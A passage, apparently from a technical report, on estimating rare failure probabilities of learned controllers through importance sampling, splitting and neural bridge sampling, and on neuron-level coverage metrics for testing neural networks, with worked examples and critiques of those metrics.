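A real scenario contains many random quantities, often at every time step of a simulation. Its weight is the product of one factor per quantity, so it can vary enormously even if each factor is close to 1. To address this, Corso and colleagues trained a proposal that chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. They tested it on a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, where it used fewer samples than plain simulation and was more accurate. A developer can also base the proposal on a network that predicts which scenarios will fail.

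### The cross-entropy method

The example above was easy because the developer knew where the failures were. The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal in rounds. In each round, the developer draws scenarios from the current proposal, ranks them by how close they came to failing, and refits the proposal to the worst fraction, using the usual weights. The refitting minimizes a standard measure of the difference between the proposal and the ideal one.

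Suppose the developer starts with the original distribution in the wind example and, in each round, refits only the centre to the highest tenth of the draws. In the first round, that tenth lies above 1.3, and the centre moves to about 1.8. In the second, the cut-off rises to about 3.0 and the centre to 3.3. By the third round, about a quarter of the draws exceed 4, so the developer stops raising the cut-off and refits to the actual failures. The centre settles near 4.2, which is about as efficient as a centre of 4.

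### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. If F₁ to F₅ are increasingly severe conditions and F₅ is failure, then

P = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₅ given F₄)

If each of the five stages has a probability of 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. For a normal disturbance, the thresholds would be 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26.

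The developer might draw 20,000 scenarios and keep the 2,000 that came closest to failing, which set the first threshold. A program then makes small random changes to these 2,000 until there are again 20,000 scenarios beyond that threshold. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the scenarios' real relative probabilities. The closest tenth of the new scenarios sets the second threshold, and the process repeats. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers to compare splitting, which takes about 100,000 runs, with plain simulation, which takes 10 million for a 10% relative error.

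If the scenarios in every stage were independent, 20,000 runs per stage would give an error of about √(5 × 9/20,000), or 5%. The true error is larger because many scenarios are altered copies of the same few ancestors.

Splitting also needs a score for how close a scenario came to failing. The highest line loading is a natural score for overloads, but a wrong switching decision may come without warning. Wang and colleagues replace the hand-made score with a learned one. A neural network converts each scenario into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. They tested the method on an image classifier misreading handwritten digits, where plain simulation could supply the true answer, and the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with conventional splitting. But the method needs labelled failures to start with, and it could give a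 safe score to a failure unlike them.

### Neural bridge sampling

In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds of splitting with gradual ones. At stage k, they draw scenarios in proportion to

p(x) × e^(−βₖ × margin)

The margin measures how far the scenario is from failing and is zero once it fails. β is zero at the first stage, so the scenarios have their real probabilities. As β rises, safe scenarios become less likely, until nearly all the draws are failures.

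Each stage reduces the total of this expression over all scenarios. Multiplying these reductions together, then correcting for the safe scenarios that remain, gives P. The method measures each reduction by comparing two neighbouring stages through an intermediate distribution, the "bridge". This works well only if the stages overlap, so a neural network learns to warp the space of scenarios so that each stage resembles the same bell-shaped distribution. The method also uses the slope of the margin to steer new scenarios towards failure.

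Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations, or fewer for failures that were easier to reach. The table shows the typical relative error of the estimated failure probability over ten trials.

| System | Failure probability per 100,000 | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 0.36 | 109% | 13% | 7% |
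| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First rocket | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| First racing controller | 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Second racing controller | 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The rockets had to land within 15 metres of a target in random gusts of wind described by 100 numbers. The racing controllers were neural networks that drove from images on randomly generated tracks. Their average scores were almost equal, at 903 and 899, but the first was about 2.6 times as likely to score 150 or less. The true rates for the racers are also uncertain, since they come from 2 million plain simulations with only about 50 and 19 failures. The table's errors for the racers include only the spread between trials, not this uncertainty.

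Other researchers had formally verified a neural network controller for the car on the hill, covering every starting position in a certain range with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. The failures formed such a thin, curved region that splitting did worse than plain simulation.

According to their theory, the advantage over plain simulation grows roughly as 1/(P × (ln P)²), where P is the probability of failure. If P falls from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, the advantage grows by a factor of about 50.

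*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) extends these ideas to systems with several kinds of failure by combining splitting with importance sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extend them to systems whose own actions are random. They change an AI model's weights so that it takes the rare actions more often, then correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

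### Rare overloads in power grids

Grid researchers have applied the cross-entropy method to short circuits on one of the three conductors of a high-voltage line. These faults are common and usually harmless. Protection equipment disconnects the conductor and reconnects it a fraction of a second later. Occasionally, the resulting power swing overloads a distant line or transformer long enough to start a cascade of failures.

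In *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) studied rare overloads on a 240-bus model of the western North American grid. A detailed electrical simulation takes about half a minute of computing per simulated second. Estimating a probability of one in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs, or almost a year of computing if each run simulates ten seconds. They therefore fitted two parameters of a much simpler model to 1,150 detailed simulations and ran the search on the simpler model.

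Each scenario specifies one of 329 lines and how long its conductor stays disconnected. The search runs for 20 rounds of 250 scenarios and updates the proposal using the 25 worst from each round. Almada and colleagues then hold the proposal fixed and draw a new batch of scenarios to estimate the probabilities. The resulting map gives, for each initial fault, the probability that each other line will spend more than a set time above its limit.

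The method estimates the risk of a first overload but does not follow any cascade after it. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) does, by simulating every pair of line outages except those involving a line whose loss alone would split the grid. For each pair, it removes the lines that become overloaded and recalculates the flows until the overloads stop or the grid splits. But it counts every pair equally, so the share of pairs that lead to a blackout is not the probability of a blackout.

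Neither study includes a learned controller. A controller that switches lines or changes generator outputs would alter which faults lead to overloads, so a developer would have to estimate the probabilities again with the controller in the simulation.

### A missed way of failing

A proposal that ignores one way of failing can give an estimate that is far too low but looks very precise. Suppose the controller in the wind example fails if x exceeds 4 or falls below −3. The true failure probability is then 138 in 100,000. With 10,000 draws centred on 4, the estimate would almost certainly be about 3.2 in 100,000, less than a fortieth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 2%.

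The estimate is still correct on average over endless repetitions, but this doesn't help in practice because a draw from this proposal falls below −3 only about once in 780 billion attempts. Such a draw would have a weight of at least 485 million, which would make the estimate enormous. Until one occurs, the estimate includes only the failures above 4.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this result for a general version of the example and demonstrate it on a problem with two random inputs and two separate ways of failing. A cross-entropy search with a single bell-shaped proposal found only one way of failing and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, although its apparent relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting, which doesn't use a proposal, still underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. A cross-entropy search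 with two bell-shaped components performed well, but choosing two required knowing how many ways of failing there were.

The usual diagnostics do not guard against a proposal distribution that misses a failure region. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists very large importance weights as a sign of a poor proposal, but they appear only if the sampler happens to draw a sample from the missed region.

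One safeguard, called defensive importance sampling, is to draw some of the scenarios from the original distribution. If half of the 10,000 draws in the wind example came from that distribution, about seven of them would fall below −3, enough to expose the problem. No weight could exceed 2, because the combined proposal density is always at least half the original density. However, this safeguard reveals only failures that plain simulation would probably have found. If the missed type of failure had a probability of one in 100,000, the 5,000 draws from the original distribution would have a 95% chance of missing it.

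### An upper bound from dominating points

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the probability of failure. Their method first finds a region that must contain every failure, including those nobody has seen, and then estimates the probability of that region.

The first step assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario fails, every scenario at least as extreme in all its quantities also fails. Suppose the quantities are an unexpected rise in load and an unexpected loss of wind power. If the controller handles a rise of 2 and a loss of 3, it must also handle every combination of smaller rises and losses. One successful run therefore rules out failure in a whole rectangle of scenarios. The method treats every scenario outside these rectangles as a possible failure.

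The edge of this region has a huge number of corners. Arief and colleagues smooth the edge by training a ReLU network to classify scenarios, then adjusting the network's cut-off until its failure region covers all the uncleared space. The resulting region is somewhat larger, so the bound remains valid.

They then look for the region's dominating points, which are the most likely scenarios in its different parts. A solver finds the most likely point in the region, draws a flat surface through it, and sets aside everything on the far side as covered by that point. It repeats this on what remains until nothing is left. In the wind example, the dominating points are 4 and −3. The final proposal is a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, one around each dominating point, so it covers every separate part of the region.

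On the two-input problem, the upper bounds were always above the true probability. A second test simulated a car following a human driver for 60 seconds while the lead car's acceleration changed randomly 15 times. A fixed formula, not a neural network, controlled the following car. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. At one setting of the car's maximum acceleration and braking, the smoothed region had 42 dominating points and the jagged one had 5,644. Arief and colleagues estimated that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million at this setting would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The true crash rate was unknown, so this test could not confirm that the bound was correct.

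The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption, which is doubtful for many learned controllers. A neural network may handle a large loss of wind well because its training data included many such losses, yet fail at a moderate loss that the data did not include. Even with a perfect controller, a slightly higher load might trigger protection equipment that prevents a worse outcome. In either case, a successful run would lead the method to mark a rectangle as safe when it still contains failures. The method also requires a known input distribution whose extreme values become rare quickly, as they do in a normal distribution. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory beyond the normal case but keeps both requirements.

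Other guarantees, such as the one in *SCARCE*, instead limit how far the estimate can rise above the true probability. Its inequality gives at most a 5% chance that the estimate will ever exceed 20 times the true value. This protects against declaring a system much more dangerous than it is, but a developer who wants to claim a low failure rate needs protection against an estimate that is too low.

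### The simulator and the assumed probabilities

All these methods estimate how often the simulated system fails under the assumed probabilities. More runs reduce the sampling error but do not correct mistakes in the simulated system or the assumed probabilities.

The estimated probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to the tail of the distribution, the part that describes extreme values. If the standard deviation in the first wind example is 1.1 instead of 1, the chance of exceeding 4 rises from 3.2 to about 14 in 100,000. The shape of the tail can matter even more. A Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation as the normal, gives 179 in 100,000, or 56 times the original estimate. The two distributions are hard to tell apart in everyday data, because 95.4% of values fall within two standard deviations of the mean for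 the normal and 95.1% for the t-distribution.

*Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) estimates the probability that a power grid's voltages will collapse. It finds the most likely combination of loads that would cause a collapse, then calculates the total probability from the distance to that point and the curvature of the stability limit around it. For a five-bus grid, the estimate was within 5% of the simulated value whenever the collapse probability was below one in 1,000. But raising the assumed standard deviation of the loads by 31% increased the probability of collapse almost 5,000-fold, from about 1.6 in 10 billion to 8 in 10 million.

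The same paper replaces the single normal distribution for a two-bus grid with a mixture in which a quarter of the cases come from a more heavily loaded state. At the smallest spread tested, the mixture made collapse about 900 times as likely. A developer who fitted one normal distribution to all seasons could similarly underestimate the probability of collapse.

Almada and colleagues' map of overloads depends on both kinds of assumption. They assume that the time a conductor stays disconnected is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.1 seconds, so about one fault in 3,000 lasts longer than 0.8 seconds. If the mean were 0.2 seconds, one in 55 would.

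They also had to correct their simplified model against the detailed one. A line with two of its three conductors in service would, by a simple count, keep two thirds of its normal ability to transfer power, but the fitted value was lower. They fitted the model to faults on 25 lines, tested it on 25 others, and then applied it to all 329. A model error on the remaining lines would affect the estimated probabilities without increasing their apparent sampling error.

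A developer can check how the estimate depends on the assumed scenario distribution without running new simulations. Only p(x) in the weights changes, so the developer can reweight the stored runs, provided the proposal distribution sampled the scenarios that matter under the new p(x). Repeating this for several plausible distributions gives a range of failure probabilities, which may well be much wider than the statistical error. Checking the simulator requires measurements from the real system, which are scarcest for rare events.

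### Training on the failures found

Besides an estimate, these methods produce failing scenarios that a developer can use to improve the system. In *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2025) used splitting on a modified nine-bus grid to collect rare cases of instability after a fault. They analysed which uncertain inputs contributed most and designed changes to the grid to eliminate those cases. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, Scher and colleagues use the estimate directly to adjust a robot's controller or planned path and reduce its probability of failure.

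The developer of a learned controller can add the failing scenarios to the training data, with correct actions as labels, or train the controller on them with reinforcement learning. Training must still include ordinary scenarios, as the experiments on PF∆ showed. The developer can use the importance weights to restore the real balance of scenarios in the training loss.

Once used in training, these failures no longer give an independent test of the controller. The proposal is also out of date, because it concentrates on failures the search found in the old controller, and retraining may have created new ones elsewhere.

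Suppose the old controller fails when x is above 4 or below −4.2, with a total probability of 4.5 in 100,000. The developer finds only the failures above 4 and fixes them all by retraining. A new test with the old proposal, even with fresh draws, would almost certainly find no failures and give an estimate of zero. The true probability of failure would still be 1.3 in 100,000. Every retrained version therefore needs a new search for ways it can fail, then a test on scenarios that were not used in the search or the training.

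## Coverage measured inside the neural network

A retrained controller can fail in scenarios that the old version handled correctly. A coverage score based on load, wind and outages cannot reflect this, because it depends only on the scenarios. Researchers have therefore defined scores based on the network's activations, which change when its weights change.

### Reasons to look inside

Scenarios that look varied can exercise the same computation. The neuron described earlier, max(0, 2L − 3W − 1), is active only when load L is high and wind output W is low. A developer could put scenarios in 88 of the 100 cells of load and wind without activating it. Input coverage would be 88%, but the tests would not show how this neuron affects the controller's output when it is active.

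The gap is more serious if the training data never activated the neuron either. Training adjusts the weights on a neuron's outgoing connections in proportion to its activation. If the activation is always zero, the adjustments are zero too, and the weights stay close to their random starting values. When a scenario first activates the neuron, it then adds an arbitrary amount to the next layer's input.

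Developers also can't list every relevant condition in advance. *DeepXplore* gives the example of a network that tells cars from faces, in which one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. A random test set is unlikely to include a face with a red nose, and few people would think to add one. A program with access to the activations could search for an image that activates both neurons, even if nobody had thought of that combination.

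The same paper tested whether different kinds of input activate different neurons. It compared 200 pairs of images on LeNet-5, a network of 268 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. Activations therefore carry some information about the kind of input, although this experiment does not show that errors lie in the inactive neurons.

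### Scores for individual neurons

Neuron coverage is the simplest score. For a threshold t, it is

neuron coverage = (neurons with an activation above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose a developer tests a controller with one layer of four neurons at three operating points. The table shows each neuron's activation at those points and its activation range in the training data.

| Neuron | Ordinary hour (L = 0.6, W = 0.4) | Busy hour (L = 0.8, W = 0.3) | Stormy night (L = 0.3, W = 0.9) | Training range |
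|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = max(0, 2L − 3W − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| B = max(0, 2W − L) | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 to 1.2 |
| C = max(0, L + W − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.8 |
| D = max(0, L − W) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 |

With a threshold of zero, the tests cover B, C and D, so neuron coverage is 75%. A fourth test with 90% load and 20% wind would activate A and raise the score to 100%, whether or not the controller handled that test correctly.

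A single threshold treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 10. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer scores that use the training ranges. They expected defects both inside these ranges, where a network normally works, and outside them. For k-multisection coverage, the developer divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test reaches) / (k × number of neurons)

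With k = 2, the tests reach one section each for A, B and C and both sections for D, which is five of eight, or 62.5%. A's activation of zero counts here because zero lies in its lower section. With k = 10, the same tests reach only 9 of 40 sections, or 22.5%. Three tests can reach at most 12 of those 40 sections, or 30%, because each test reaches at most one section per neuron.

Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range:

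boundary coverage = (neurons above their training maximum + neurons below their training minimum) / (2 × number of neurons)

Only B leaves its range, reaching 1.5 on the stormy night, so boundary coverage is one in eight, or 12.5%. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% on this network, because a ReLU neuron whose training minimum is zero cannot fall below zero.

Strong-activation coverage counts only the upper limits:

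strong-activation coverage = (neurons above their training maximum) / (number of neurons)

This gives 25%. The names are not standard. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* defines boundary coverage by the upper limit alone, so developers who report this score need to give the formula.

Top-k coverage compares neurons within a layer:

top-k coverage = (neurons among the k most active in their layer in at least one test) / (number of neurons)

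With k = 1, C is the most active neuron in the first two tests and B in the third, so the score is 50%.

All these scores treat each neuron separately, but the linear formula a ReLU network applies depends on which neurons are active together. Four neurons have up to 16 on/off patterns, and 268 neurons have up to 2²⁶⁸, though many of those may be impossible. Tests can therefore achieve complete neuron coverage while missing almost all the possible patterns.

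### Criteria adapted from aviation software

Guidance for avionics software requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which is stricter than statement coverage, for the most critical programs. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

Suppose a program disconnects customers if the frequency is low or a line is overloaded, provided that no operator has blocked the action. Four tests are enough:

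- In the first, the frequency and the line are normal and there is no block, so the program does nothing.
- In the second, only the frequency is low, and the program disconnects customers.
- In the third, only the line is overloaded, and the program again disconnects customers.
- In the fourth, the line is overloaded but an operator has blocked the action, so the program does nothing.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted this rule by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Their closest counterpart to MC/DC is sign-sign coverage, which looks at whether a neuron's weighted sum is negative before the ReLU is applied. Two tests cover a pair of neurons i and j in adjacent layers if

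- i changes sign between the tests,
- no other neuron in i's layer changes sign, and
- j changes sign.

The score is the fraction of pairs that are covered. In one of their examples, three neurons in a layer have sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for the first input and −1, 2 and −1 for the second. Only the first neuron changes sign, because zero counts as positive. A neuron in the next layer also changes sign, from 0.8 to −14, so the two inputs cover the pair made up of that neuron and the first one.

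Three related criteria replace one or both sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value. A neuron can change sign even when no neuron before it does, and sign-sign coverage would miss this.

These criteria are much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. Two adjacent layers of 200 neurons each form 40,000 pairs, and two ordinary inputs rarely differ in the sign of just one neuron. Developers therefore have to construct the tests. Sun and colleagues do this with concolic testing, which starts from an input already run. For a fixed pattern of signs, a ReLU network is linear, so a linear program can find the smallest change to the input that produces the required pattern. For larger networks, they use a gradient search instead.

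### Surprise coverage

Another approach compares a test with the training data. Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argued that a good test should be surprising relative to that data, but not excessively so. Kim measured surprise from the activation trace, the list of activations an input produces in selected neurons.

*Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two versions. The likelihood version uses kernel density estimation to calculate how common similar traces were in training. If f(x) is the estimated density at the trace of input x, then

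surprise = −ln f(x)

The distance version, for a network that chooses between classes such as "switch" and "wait", is

surprise = (distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class) / (distance from that training trace to the nearest one of another class)

Both measures can grow without limit. To turn them into a coverage score, the developer chooses a maximum U and divides the range from 0 to U into m buckets:

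surprise coverage = (buckets that contain at least one test) / m

If U is 2 and there are 20 buckets, tests with surprises of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.85 fill two buckets, which gives a coverage of 10%. But reducing each test to a single number loses a lot of information. A frosty evening and a stormy night would fill the same bucket if they were equally far from the training data, even in opposite directions.

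### How DeepXplore generates tests

An activation score can help a developer choose new inputs, but a test also needs a correct answer to compare with the network's output. *DeepXplore* avoids labelling inputs by hand. It runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree.

The program starts with a seed input that all the networks place in the same class. It randomly selects one network j to change its answer and one neuron n that no test has activated so far. It then tries to increase

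Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ aₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to the original class, and the sum covers all networks except j. The second term pushes network j away from the original class, while the third raises the activation of neuron n. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these terms.

The program calculates how each part of the input affects this total, changes the input slightly in the direction that increases the total, and repeats. This resembles training, except that the input changes and the weights stay fixed. When network j's prediction differs from the others', the program saves the input, updates the list of activated neurons and moves on to another seed.

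Constraints keep the inputs realistic. For images, the program may only change the overall brightness or add dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. A version for power grids would need constraints that keep power balanced and equipment within its physical limits.

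The researchers tested 15 networks on five data sets of digits, photographs, driving scenes and malicious software. DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three driving networks, starting from 2,000 seeds. Across all the networks, finding a disagreement took an average of less than a second on a laptop. The generated inputs covered about 34% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, and 33% more than adversarial examples.

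To isolate the effect of neuron coverage, the researchers ran the search on handwritten digits with λ₂ set to 0 and then to 1. In three trials, coverage rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The total pixel change from the seed images rose by 7% to 30%, but the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. The paper treats the larger pixel change as greater diversity, but this is weak evidence of finding more faults, since a large change to an image can expose the same fault as a small one.

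Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of failure. If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore cannot find it. The DeepXplore paper considers this unlikely for independently built networks, but Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, observed such shared mistakes, as well as correct answers that the method marked as errors. Grid controllers trained on the same simulated data would share any gap in those data, so their agreement on cases in that gap would be weak evidence that they are correct.

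### Thresholds, scaling and layers

DeepXplore also measured the coverage of ordinary test data. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 images in the standard test set of handwritten digits together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. These figures suggest that full neuron coverage is hard to reach and that a large test set can leave many neurons uncovered.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes a test by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random digit images brought neuron coverage close to 100%. Sekhon found that, with a threshold of zero, two inputs could cover every neuron in LeNet-1, the smallest network DeepXplore tested. Nearly all of this network's neurons exceeded that threshold for most inputs.

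The threshold can explain much of this difference. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) calculated neuron coverage at four thresholds in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. The table shows their results for two digit-recognition networks, a photograph classifier (ResNet20), and a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline (TinyTaxiNet).

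| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.6% | 100% | 67.7% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 76.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 63.8% | 99.2% | 61.8% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 59.4% | 14.0% | 52.9% |

The ranking of the four networks also changes with the threshold, even though the tests and networks stay the same. ResNet20 appears to be the most thoroughly tested at a threshold of 0.5 but the least at 0.75.

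Another problem with a threshold above zero is that the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose a developer multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the neuron's activation is ten times as large. In the four-neuron example, only B exceeds a threshold of 0.75. Rescaling C and D would raise the score from 25% to 75%. Rescaling does not change k-multisection coverage, because each neuron's training range grows by the same factor as its activation.

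*DeepXplore* rescales activations when layers have different ranges. For each input, it uses

scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

In the busy hour, the activations 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.5 become 0, 0, 1 and 0.83. Across the three tests, B, C and D now exceed 0.75, so coverage is again 75% instead of 25%. But the most active neuron in a layer always gets a scaled value of 1, even if its original activation was tiny. The score therefore depends on a neuron's activation relative to the other neurons in its layer, as top-k coverage does.

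Neuron coverage also depends on which layers are counted. DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of the digit networks in about seven seconds from nine seeds, but this excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. The LeNet-1 percentages from Usman and colleagues correspond to 42 neurons, compared with 52 in *DeepXplore*, so the two groups probably counted different layers. On the same 10,000 images, at a threshold of 0.75, Usman and colleagues obtained 23.8% coverage and *DeepXplore* reported 57.7%. The two groups also trained their networks separately, which may explain part of the difference.

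The TinyTaxiNet score of 67.7% means that 23 of 34 neurons were covered and 11 stayed inactive throughout 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues point out that an uncovered neuron may be unnecessary, in which case a developer could remove it, or the tests may have missed the conditions that activate it. Checking the training data helps to distinguish these cases. If a neuron was active in training but not in the tests, the test set lacks some condition that the training data contained.

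### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried to remove arbitrary thresholds altogether. They argued that neurons in a layer work together, so a score should describe how their activations vary jointly. They listed eight requirements for such a score:

- Four concern what it measures: the exact activations, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs, and where those outputs are dense or sparse.
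- Four are practical: the score should be able to use information from the training data, run efficiently as matrix calculations, update cheaply after each new test, and need no settings from the user.

Their score, Neural Coverage, uses covariance, which measures whether two neurons rise and fall together. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of neurons i and j, then

cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ)

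The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, which shows how widely its activation spreads. For a layer of m neurons, the score is

layer score = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

Neural Coverage is the sum of the layer scores.

To test it, Yuan and colleagues made 10,000 images, as many as in the original test set, by adding random noise to 100 photographs. On one network, these noisy copies raised 100-section coverage by 27 percentage points over the training data, while the original test images raised it by 8.5. Neural Coverage increased by 0.05 with the noisy copies and by 1.03 with the original test images. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the older scores respond to the number of images or their dissimilarity to the training data, while Neural Coverage responds to diversity.

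### Objections to the design

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that Neural Coverage does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped develop the competing surprise measures, but readers can check the paper's main objection with simple arithmetic.

Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is zero and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Two more tests give +5 and −5, and the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set includes everything in the smaller one, yet its score is lower. (These activations come from a neuron without a ReLU, since a ReLU's output cannot be negative.)

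Because adding a test can lower the variance, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when a new test raises it. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program discards +5 and −5, and the final variance is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the program adds the other two, so the final score is 37.5% lower for the same four tests.

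Kim and colleagues measured the effect of test order on three image classifiers by shuffling each test set 20 times. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the difference ranged from 7.46% to 10.42%. A developer could therefore see the score change by several percent when only the order of the tests had changed.

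Adding the layer scores can also let one layer dominate the total. In every combination of network and data set that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. Layers with larger activations have larger covariances, and multiplying a layer's activations by ten multiplies its score by 100. A gap in an earlier layer's coverage could therefore have almost no effect on the total.

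The sum also doesn't show how the neurons are related. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, each neuron with a variance of 4. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 are correlated, with a covariance of 2. Both layers have the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the activations spread. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. But the determinant is zero if any neuron never changes, like neuron A in the four-neuron example, and it can still fall when the developer adds tests.

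They also question the test that used noisy photographs, because slightly altered copies may look alike to a person and still produce varied activations. Noisy copies of 100 photographs closely reproduced the original test set's overall distribution of activations when each photograph came from a different cluster of activations, but not when all 100 came from a single cluster. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that the original images were more diverse, so their comparison cannot establish which score measures diversity correctly.

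### Requirements for a usable score

According to Kim and colleagues, a coverage criterion needs three properties:

- Adding tests must never lower the score. If test set Y includes every test in X, then coverage(X) ≤ coverage(Y).
- The order of the tests must not affect the score.
- The score must have a known maximum, so that a developer can set a target and decide when to stop.

Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage have all three properties if the developer fixes the thresholds and ranges in advance. Each covered neuron or section stays covered, and the maximum is 100%. Surprise coverage gains these properties when the developer divides the surprise values into buckets. However, someone must choose the thresholds, sections or buckets, a choice that Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

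Kim and colleagues think a continuous score based on volume might meet the first two requirements. For example, a developer could draw balls around the tests' activations, as described earlier for operating points, and measure the volume the balls cover. Adding a test could never reduce this volume, and the order of the tests would not matter. However, the volume would be hard to calculate for a layer with hundreds of neurons.

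They also recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, as software tools do for each file or function. A developer could then see that tests had exercised the last layer thoroughly but not the first. The drawback is that two test sets may no longer have a clear ranking, because each may cover a different layer better.

### Neural Coverage as a guide to new tests

A program that generates tests needs a quick signal that a new input has produced activations unlike earlier ones, but it does not need a score with a meaningful maximum. Kim and colleagues accept that Neural Coverage can be useful for this and describe the experiment that tested it as properly designed.

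In that experiment, Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 test photographs and altered them by changing the brightness or contrast, by moving, rotating or resizing the image, by blurring it, or by applying an artistic style. The program kept an altered image if the change was within set limits and the image raised the chosen coverage score, then used it as a starting point for further changes. Each search stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours.

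| Guide | Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 images | Wrong answers on ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Neural Coverage | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The search guided by k-multisection coverage produced no images because none of its changes raised the score. Much smaller changes can raise Neural Coverage, so the search guided by that metric nearly always found an image to keep. The random search did not limit how much an image could change, so comparing it with the guided searches does not isolate the effect of the coverage score.

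Many of the wrong answers may also come from the same fault, since the program repeatedly alters images it has already kept. But the guided search did more than repeat a few mistakes. The wrong answers on ImageNet were spread over 732 of the 1,000 classes with Neural Coverage, compared with 595 with random changes.

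## Experiments on whether coverage scores predict failures found

Several research groups have tested whether test sets with higher coverage scores expose more failures, which would give developers good reason to raise the scores. The groups built many test sets for the same network, calculated a coverage score for each set and counted the network's wrong answers. Most of the networks classify images, though a few estimate steering angles or recognize spoken words.

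### The effect of test-set size

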